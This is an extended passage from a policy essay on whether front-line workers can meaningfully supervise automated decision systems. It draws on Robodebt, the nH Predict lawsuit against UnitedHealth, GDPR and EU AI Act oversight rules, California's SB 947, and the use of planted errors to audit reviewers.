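The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its *Report* in July 2023. In it, Holmes blamed more than the software, arguing that politicians need to stop portraying taxpayers and welfare recipients as opponents. The commission also examined how administering the scheme had affected staff. Its recommendations, according to the Goulburn Post, include "genuine and receptive" consultation with front-line staff on new programmes and a period of front-line work for senior executives. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

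Individual officials have faced fairly mild consequences. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024) reports that four people still in the public service received sanctions, including fines, demotions and reprimands, and that no framework existed for punishing those who had left. Many of the officials under investigation argued that they had behaved ethically because they had followed the rules. The Australian Public Service Commission replied that they should have asked whether the policy was sound and fair. That standard is reasonable for a senior official who helped design the scheme, but much harsher for a compliance officer who raised that very question with a manager and heard nothing back.

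### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. About half of those eligible get it through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. After a hospital stay, a patient may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it. naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, handles these decisions for UnitedHealth's own plans and for other insurers.

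nH Predict, the algorithm at issue in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, estimates a patient's length of stay, likely recovery and needs after discharge. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth uses the result in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for care. UnitedHealth denies this and describes nH Predict as a planning tool.

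UnitedHealth Group describes its staff's roles in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals) deal with patients and facilities. They can see the nH Predict algorithm's forecast and may approve care, but they may not deny it. A coordinator who cannot establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physician medical directors. According to UnitedHealth, only these physicians deny coverage, and they do so without relying on nH Predict.

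By this description, a coordinator has more authority than a subpostmaster or a Robodebt officer. If the forecast is 20 days and the patient clearly needs 30, the coordinator can approve the extra days. The arrangement favors the patient, since a coordinator acting alone can err only by being too generous.

The plaintiffs' central allegation about staff is that they did not really have this freedom. They say that UnitedHealth set a target of keeping stays in skilled nursing facilities within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. The allegation draws on reporting by the health news site STAT. Brown (2023), summarising that reporting, writes that former employees were told they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. In *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc* (2024), plaintiffs make the same allegation about Humana, another insurer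 that used naviHealth. UnitedHealth Group denied the paragraphs about the target and the discipline in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

How tight such a target would be depends on whether managers applied it to each patient or to the average. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so a target for each patient would leave the coordinator no room. With a target for the average, a coordinator with 50 such patients would have 10 days to spare across 1,000 projected days. One patient who needed two extra weeks would use up that allowance, unless others went home early. Either version would give coordinators a reason not to use the authority they formally had.

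The algorithm could also influence denials even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, although the company says the final schedule depends on their clinical judgement. Each review can lead to a referral to a physician and then a denial. If, for illustration, each review had a 10% chance of wrongly ending a patient's coverage, the risk of a wrong denial would be 19% over two reviews and 34% over four. A forecast that led to earlier and more frequent reviews could therefore increase denials even if no physician saw the forecast. Neither side's filings show whether this happens.

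Patients appeal first to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer, with further stages after that. The plaintiffs allege that staff refused to show patients and doctors their nH Predict reports because the information was proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this. If the allegation is true, patients were appealing a decision without seeing a report that may have influenced it.

The lawsuit's best-known claim, that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", deserves caution. The plaintiffs base it on the share of denials reversed on appeal, and they plead that share "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the study they cite covered a different type of insurance, plans sold under the Affordable Care Act.

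Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole show why a reversal rate differs from an error rate. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that patients appealed about 12% of denied authorisation requests in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Taking 80% and assuming that every successful appeal exposed a wrong denial, at least 0.12 × 0.8, or 9.6%, of denials were wrong. If every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong, the share would be 97.6%. It is hard to tell where in that range the true share lies, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some may be too sick to do so. These figures cover all insurers and many kinds of care, so they are weak evidence about nH Predict in particular.

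The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth admits that it did not cover his care after the denial, but does not admit that the denial was wrong. The plaintiffs want more than the cost of care, arguing in the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that everyone in the proposed class overpaid for insurance that promised human review and did not provide it.

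No court has found that UnitedHealth did what the plaintiffs allege. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept to its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The case will therefore be decided on this narrow contract question, although the public sees it as a dispute over whether the algorithm was any good.

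The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the plaintiffs much of the internal evidence they wanted from UnitedHealth. The court ordered the company to produce evaluation and disciplinary records for coordinators and medical directors back to November 2017, rejecting its argument that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. UnitedHealth must also hand over documents about how nH Predict works and how the company's AI review board oversaw the tool, but not the source code. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* adds that the company must name the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

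The order also cites a Senate investigation finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as an algorithm, so the increase alone doesn't show which of them was responsible. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

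By the autumn of 2026 no judge had certified the case as a class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The court also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. Its earlier *Scheduling Order* (2025) scheduled expert evidence for the trial to run until April 2027, so a verdict is some way off.

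### What each worker was missing

The table separates lack of technical access from lack of permission and shows what each organisation did with the warnings it received.

| Case | Technical access | Permission | The organisation's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Missing. Subpostmasters could not inspect or correct the software | Limited. They could not refuse a shortfall without risking their contract | The Post Office treated complaints as excuses |
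| Robodebt | Partly present. Officers could see the file and recalculate some debts | Restricted by instructions | Senior officials continued despite warnings from staff, lawyers and a tribunal |
| nH Predict | Present for approving care, by UnitedHealth's account | Disputed. Plaintiffs allege targets and discipline | Not established |

A technical fix would have helped subpostmasters most. With a "dispute" button and access to the full records, the subpostmaster in a case like Dalmellington's could have pointed out that the system had recorded the same £8,000 delivery four times. When a fault left no obvious pattern, even good records might have meant little to a shopkeeper, who would have needed someone at Fujitsu to investigate.

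Robodebt's officers mainly needed permission to cancel any debt that rested only on averaging. With it, an officer could have cleared such a debt in minutes. But this would have protected only people whose files reached an officer. Many recipients paid without disputing the debt, because they trusted the government's arithmetic or could no longer find their payslips. Protecting them required someone senior to stop the averaging.

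If the plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit are right, UnitedHealth would have to remove the target and the threat of discipline to fix the problem, and adding a new software control would not help. If UnitedHealth is right, coordinators already have the authority they need, and patients' objections are to the physicians' decisions.

In the first two cases, the organisation's failure to act on warnings probably did more harm than the front-line workers' lack of power. In the Robodebt case, the department had heard from its own staff, its critics in the press and the tribunal by the end of March 2017, but the scheme ran for another 32 of its 53 months. If the wrongful recoveries had been spread evenly over all 53 months, stopping at that point would have spared about 60% of the victims, or some 230,000 people. The real number is probably higher, because the scheme was small in its first year.

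The Post Office and Robodebt's officials ignored warnings in different ways. The Post Office handled each subpostmaster as a separate problem, so reports that would have been alarming together looked like individual excuses. Its chair, Railton, has since said that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025). Robodebt's officials learned of the general problem from legal advice and complaints, but carried on anyway. A better reporting system might have helped the Post Office see the pattern, but it would have done little for Robodebt, where the people at the top had reasons not to want the answer. Those warnings needed to reach someone outside the department with the power to stop the scheme, which a court eventually did.

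Robodebt does not fit the usual picture of the moral crumple zone, because its front-line staff were mostly not blamed for the debts. The department's customers bore the consequences of its mistake. Subpostmasters did absorb the blame for the software, and for far longer than the operators in the accidents Elish describes.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

The three cases are known because they caused great harm or led to a large lawsuit. Systems that work don't lead to royal commissions, so these cases support only limited conclusions about request-only roles in general.

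Studying only the scandals can't show whether ignoring staff warnings makes a scandal more likely. Suppose that staff raise serious warnings about 300 automated services. Managers ignore the warnings about 200 of them, and 10 of those services end in scandal. Managers act on the warnings about the other 100, and one ends in scandal. Ignoring staff is a bad idea here because it raises the risk of scandal from 1% to 5%. Someone who studied only the 11 scandals would find ignored warnings in 10 of them, or 91%, and might wrongly conclude that ignoring staff nearly always leads to disaster. But ignored warnings would also appear in 91% of the scandals if managers had ignored 910 out of 1,000 warnings and the risk had been the same either way.

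Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators who know the software was faulty can search millions of documents for the e-mails that reported the faults. A manager at the time would have received those e-mails among others about faults that turned out to be trivial or imaginary. This is a weaker excuse for the Post Office and Robodebt's officials than it might be for others, because so many people gave them the same warning over so many years.

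The records also have gaps. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported that it had so little direct evidence of what had happened that it had to rely heavily on e-mails and briefing papers. Such documents do not record concerns that staff raised only in conversation or decided not to mention. In a lawsuit, each side chooses what to emphasise, and a settlement can end the case before anyone tests the evidence.

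Inquiries are much better at establishing how a particular failure happened than at answering the wider question. They can show that a warning existed, who read it and what that person did next, which no survey or laboratory experiment can. The records that UnitedHealth has to produce may be unusually useful for the wider question, because they concern coordinators across the company, including those whose patients never complained. The experts could use them to compare the evaluations of staff who departed from the forecast with those of staff who stayed close to it.

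## What laws and courts require of the human supervisor

Laws on automated decisions try to prevent harm, often by requiring a human who can step in, whereas inquiries and lawsuits examine a failure after the harm is done. Legislators wrote most of these laws to protect borrowers, job applicants and others affected by the decisions, not the employee who supervises the system. Several still specify what that employee must be able to do, and a worker who can only make requests would not meet most of these requirements.

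### A reviewer with authority to change the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

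The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data-protection authorities, tried to stop organisations from using the word "solely" to avoid Article 22 by paying somebody to click "approve" on every decision. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles does not exempt a decision from Article 22. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* reports that the reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds.

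The hotel clerk would fail this test because they lack authority, however competent they are. The cancellation would then count as an automated decision. That would not by itself make the hotel's arrangement illegal, but the hotel would need one of the three exceptions and, in most cases, somebody with authority to review the decision if the guests asked.

Article 22 would still do little for the couple at the desk. Losing a hotel room for one night may not be a significant enough effect for the article to apply, and even if it were, the GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to respond to a request under it. The rule suits a refused loan much better than a problem that has to be solved late the same night.

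### Two rulings that looked behind the human

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

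After this ruling, a loan officer's formal authority matters less than what loan officers usually do. The test is how much they rely on the score, whether or not that reliance is justified. A low override rate may therefore be good evidence that Article 22 applies, even though it is weak evidence of bad supervision.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the work of Uber's human reviewers in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. The company said that a specialist team reviewed such cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, and they treated the decisions as automated. Uber's reviewers may well have been allowed to keep an account open, but the company could not show that they had used that power to examine the drivers'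 cases properly.

### What the EU's AI Act requires, and of whom

The AI Act applies its oversight rules to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the fields the rules cover, but does not list hotel bookings.

The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

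- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

By that standard, a stop button that left the hotel's late arrivals without keys would not be enough.

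The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. A worker who can only make requests cannot be the person assigned, at least if nobody else has the power to override and stop the system.

But these articles concern only the people whom the deployer assigns, and Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. If the hotel's agent were a high-risk system, the hotel could name a regional manager as its overseer and give the clerk no new powers. Defenders of divided oversight would approve, provided the manager could act in time. The Act sets no response time, but Article 14 requires effective oversight of high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". That is hard to reconcile with an agent that cancels bookings all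 night and an overseer who reads the tickets in the morning. The hotel's lawyers could reply that Article 14 also says the overseer's powers need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and no court has yet had to decide how much latitude this gives deployers.

Article 14 requires human approval in the strict sense only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it. A second check like this might also have helped the Waymo car in Austin. However, EU or national law can drop the requirement where lawmakers consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where mistaken identity can do the most damage.

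None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

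The rules are more lenient for older systems. If a private employer starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design afterwards, the oversight duties will never apply to that tool. Public authorities must bring their older systems into line by 2 August 2030. A company therefore has some reason to buy before the deadline and then leave the design alone, even if the software needs fixing.

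The same regulation weakened the one duty that covered ordinary staff using any AI system, high-risk or not. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently "AI literate", and now have to take measures to help them develop that literacy. The EU's stated reason was the burden on small companies. A clerk may still get some training, but it will be harder to argue that the employer broke the law by giving too little.

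### Drivers, couriers and British officials

Article 2(11) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the EU and its member states to protect workers from their employers' AI more strongly than the Act does. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, gives stronger protection to people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers.

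The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its automated decisions, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive's most unusual provision protects the overseers from dismissal and discipline for doing this job. That addresses the third version of the hotel, where the clerk may restore a booking but is marked down for it in a performance report. UnitedHealth's care coordinators would have needed the same kind of protection if the plaintiffs' allegations about targets are true.

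The directive also creates a role that can lawfully be limited to requesting changes. A platform must give workers a contact person with whom they can discuss the reasons for certain decisions. The contact person needs the authority to explain those decisions, but someone else may decide whether to change them. A worker who disagrees can request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. This division of labour is sensible because each person's powers fit the task, but a wrongly suspended courier who earns €600 a week could lose €1,200 before the reply is due.

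The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act also makes automated decisions easier to justify when they do not use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

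The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers may make regulations about what counts. The ICO's guidance on AI asks for reviewers with the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, which would rule out a worker who can only make requests. Officials who use the Home Office's IPIC tool have that authority. Whether their involvement is meaningful depends on how they use that authority, and the extra paperwork for rejecting a recommendation may discourage them from using it.

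### California's "No Robo Bosses" law

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, which restricts the use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss employees. The California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025. The trade publication HR Dive reported that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover even innocuous tools. Unions sponsored the new bill and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

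The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. It must then tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and that a human checked the result. On request, it must also describe the employee's own data. The law does not define "solely" or "primarily".

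It does not require the human to have any authority, training or seniority either, so a worker who can only make requests could probably do the job. But even a junior reviewer could block the output, because the employer may not use it to make the decision if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer could still use other evidence to dismiss the person the decision is about.

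A bigger weakness is that the law lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing an employee because it recorded 60 packages an hour against a target of 100, when a faulty scanner had missed the other 40. The reviewer opens the scan log, sees 60 and confirms the figure. Talking to the employee would probably have uncovered the fault, but witness interviews are only one of the optional sources that the law lists. A version that the California Legislature analysed in June 2026 would have required the reviewer to investigate independently.

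The bill lost other protections as it was amended. Earlier drafts, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have given employees a copy of up to 12 months of their data and let them sue for damages themselves. Now the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, and a court may also award damages. One strong provision, on the burden of proof, survived. Once somebody has shown that a system was used to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. That gives employers a reason to record what their reviewers did.

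The law forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under it or help to enforce it. A court might extend this protection to a reviewer who keeps rejecting the system's recommendations, but the text does not mention reviewers. The EU's protection for platform overseers is much clearer.

A dismissal at Andon Market, the San Francisco shop with an AI manager named Luna, shows how the law might work in an easy case. If the law had already applied when Luna recommended the dismissal, the humans who carried it out would have had to corroborate the recommendation, and checking the attendance records might have been enough. The law covers only decisions about employees, so it would not help the shop's customers if Luna made a mistake about an order.

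A companion law goes further for medicine. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that it requires licensed health workers to remain the decision-makers in clinical settings. The governor's office, in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), says the law ensures that these workers can use their own professional judgement when AI tools are involved. Such a law could help a nurse in the position of Adam Hart, who was ordered to give fluids because of a sepsis alert, but it does not apply in Nevada, where Hart works.

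### Three conditions, and a letter from Amazon

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions set a higher standard than SB 947, which leaves them in force. They cover significant decisions by larger businesses about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Businesses already using automated decision technology must comply with the main requirements from 1 January 2027. These requirements don't apply if a human is involved in the decision, but a person counts as involved only if he or she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

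The hotel clerk would fail the third condition. A 2018 letter from Amazon's lawyer to the National Labor Relations Board shows why the second also matters. A former warehouse worker in Baltimore had alleged that Amazon dismissed them for legally protected activity. The lawyer replied that the company's system tracks each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at the site for low productivity in roughly a year. When the letter became public in 2019, the company said that supervisors could override the system.

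Both statements may be true, and a supervisor who can override a dismissal has far more power than a hotel clerk. But if the system issues the warning automatically unless the supervisor stops it, a busy supervisor's inaction counts as consent. The supervisors' lack of involvement was also useful to the lawyer, because a manager who gave no input could hardly have retaliated against anyone. A company can therefore emphasize the automation when accused of a bad motive, and the supervisor's power to override when accused of letting a machine fire people. Rules that require evidence of an actual review make it harder to argue both.

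SB 947 would require a human to corroborate each dismissal of this kind. If Amazon had skipped that step for all 300, and each dismissal counted as one violation, the civil penalties would total $150,000. That is a small sum for Amazon, so the threat of damages and bad publicity would probably matter more.

| Rule | Power the human needs | If the human can only make requests |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | To change the decision | The decision counts as automated and needs an exception |
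| EU AI Act | To override the output and stop the system | Somebody else must hold these powers |
| Platform Work Directive | To override decisions; a human must take those that close accounts | They can be a contact person but not an overseer |
| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement | The decision almost certainly counts as automated |
| California, SB 947 | To corroborate the output | Probably allowed |
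| California privacy rules | To make or change the decision | The rules on automated decisions apply |

### Should the law rely on supervisors at all?

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiment with Chen, thinks most of these rules require something people cannot do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, bills, official guidelines and other documents about human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, and the rest either stressed that staff must keep their discretion or required human input to be meaningful.

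Green argues that all three share two flaws. First, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms in any of these ways. Second, as a result, a policy that relies on oversight lets an agency feel justified in adopting a bad algorithm, and lets the agency and its vendor blame a low-level employee when the algorithm fails. A request-only role is an extreme case of the second flaw, because even a perfect supervisor could not correct the algorithm.

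Green would replace this with "institutional oversight", in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for the decision at all. If it proposed human oversight, it would need empirical evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

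Robodebt is a good argument for public review in advance, which could have caught the flaw in averaging annual income because it was visible on paper. But nobody reading a justification for the Post Office's Horizon software in 1999 would have found the fault that multiplied a cash delivery in Dalmellington 16 years later. Faults like that are found when somebody at the counter notices them, so approval in advance cannot replace a worker whose reports reach someone with authority.

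The evidence against individual oversight is also less uniform than Green's summary suggests. Allegheny County's hotline workers resisted wrong scores from a tool covered by policies in Green's survey. But they had training and information that most of the policies he examined do not guarantee.

Others would rather improve the supervisor's job than stop depending on it. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what the human is there to do and then design the whole system, including the human's working conditions, around that role. Regulators could also use the four conditions for effective oversight, from causal power to fitting intentions, as a checklist. The Platform Work Directive already follows this approach by giving overseers authority and protecting them when they use it.

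The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Green's first stage would allow human oversight if an agency could show that it works, and a serious attempt to strengthen supervisors would need the same evidence. They differ over whether an agency may use the algorithm before it has good evidence. Green would forbid it, while most current laws allow it once the agency has appointed a suitable person. For decisions such as benefits and bail, where mistakes do serious harm and the people affected cannot go elsewhere, Green has the better case. Green's proposal would be excessive for a hotel's booking agent, but it applies only to governments.

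### Mistaken assumptions about authority

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sides with the repairers but agrees with much of Green's diagnosis. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which expressly offers no legal interpretation, lists assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much from human oversight. One is that a machine will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. The hotel's agent treated the couple as an ordinary no-show and did not hand over control.

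Another is that operators have the authority to decide. The EDPS points out that operators may hold back from challenging the system because they feel unqualified or fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Its example is the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise grades in 2020, when the pandemic had stopped exams. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

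That example fits request-only roles better than it fits the fearful operator. The advisers were experts on a committee, but they could not alter the result. This suggests that seniority and expertise do not make up for a lack of power, and that an organisation can give a whole committee no more power than the hotel clerk has.

The EDPS also rejects the assumption that a decision is not automated if a human supervises the system. Durham police used a tool called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed it although the decision was theirs. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes a presumption of "automation by default", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it acted alone and add safeguards to match. This rule would be useful for request-only roles, because the organisation would no longer benefit from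 describing a powerless worker as a safeguard. It would mean extra work for organisations whose staff follow a system because it is good, but they are also best able to produce evidence of that.

### Who pays, and who is covered

None of these rules settles who is liable when a supervisor had no power to prevent the harm. The GDPR and the AI Act put their duties on organisations, so a regulator would normally fine the hotel or its vendor, not the clerk. The guests could also sue the hotel for breach of contract, and the hotel could not easily blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

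Claims against the provider are harder. The European Commission proposed a directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software in products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate a couple for a lost room or a claimant for a wrongly calculated debt.

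The supervisor's own legal position depends on older law. A person is seldom negligent for failing to do what they could not do, which should protect a clerk who had no way to restore a booking. Workers are less well protected if they had a formal power that their employer discouraged them from using. The Tempe safety driver, who had a brake, was the one prosecutors charged. Employers can also discipline staff without going to court. A dated record of requests and refusals would be the clerk's best evidence in any such dispute, but none of the rules in the table requires the employer to give the clerk a copy.

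Such a record can also create a duty for the employer. Under the AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a serious enough risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A front-line worker's report could supply that reason. This duty may be the most useful part of the Act for request-only workers, although its usefulness will depend on whether regulators ask to see the reports.

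Whether the rules cover an advisory role depends on what the law regulates. Article 22 regulates decisions, so a decision still counts as automated after a company adds an adviser. Under the AI Act, an adviser is not an overseer unless the deployer assigns them that job, so a company can keep most of its staff outside Article 26 by calling them coordinators or assistants, though it must still have a real overseer somewhere. Neither law is likely to apply in many everyday services, including hotels and supermarket checkouts, because the effects are too small or the system is not high-risk. Waymo's remote assistants work under American law, where federal proposals have so far focused on how the cars behave.

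An organisation's own promises may matter more in such cases, as they do in the surviving claims against UnitedHealth. A hotel that advertised round-the-clock human supervision of its AI booking agent might have to show that the human could intervene. Without such a promise, it could limit its clerk to submitting requests and break none of these rules.

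## How to test whether supervision works in a given service

A hotel's promise of round-the-clock human supervision does not prove that the person at the desk can change what the AI system does, and neither does a job description. To find out, an auditor, employer or union can check the paperwork or watch what happens when the system makes a mistake.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why checklists and performance tests both fall short as proof of compliance with the EU's AI Act. An auditor using a checklist might confirm that overseers have heard of automation bias, have had training and have a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could pass even if its overseers are afraid to press the button. In a performance test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers count the errors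 they catch. This gives direct evidence, but it requires people trained in running experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test when the software or staff change.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with performance tests, for instance by running a test where a checklist gives unclear results. But for supervisors who can only make requests, a checklist may give a misleadingly clear result, because the request channel does exist. A better rule would be to run a test whenever a supervisor depends on someone else's answer. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one, so the auditor should set the pass mark in advance.

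Compliance-checking software has a similar weakness. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that many of these tools stop at the point where a company would have to produce evidence. Only five tools covered the article that requires deployers to give overseers authority.

### Writing down who can do what

The documentation template that Gaube and colleagues designed is a good start. One part describes the task, the AI system's known failures and the discretion of the people who work with it. Another lists the overseers, their tools, their authority and how they escalate problems. The last part covers what they monitor, how often, how they decide and how they can intervene. The organisation describes its overseers and their process separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

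In the real-time section, the invented hotel would have to enter the clerk's authority as "none" and the vendor's response time as "next morning". Gaube and colleagues found that good answers require input from people who work directly with the system. Without that input, a manager might copy the clerk's authority from a policy manual without knowing that the software blocks it.

A completed template is still the organisation's own description of itself. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes replacing claims about a human in the loop with "explicit tests of reviewing power". These would check whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. Suggested measures include the share of planted errors that reviewers detect and the share of wrong outputs corrected before they have an effect. The paper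 reports no trial of these tests. An auditor could apply them to a request-only role using planted errors, a log of requests and a trace of permissions.

### Planting errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted errors. With threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, in case it also contains a real threat.

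In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a smuggled item. Screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for planted images. Planted images are therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

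The difference may arise partly because some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate 600 planted images, and about a third seemed artificial or implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The effect on scores seems small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers estimated that screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of planted threats, instead of 11.7%, without the badly aligned images.

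A fair score for an individual takes many trials. In the airport data, about 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, if a score has consequences for the employee. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, gives the reliability of a test *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*:

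*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

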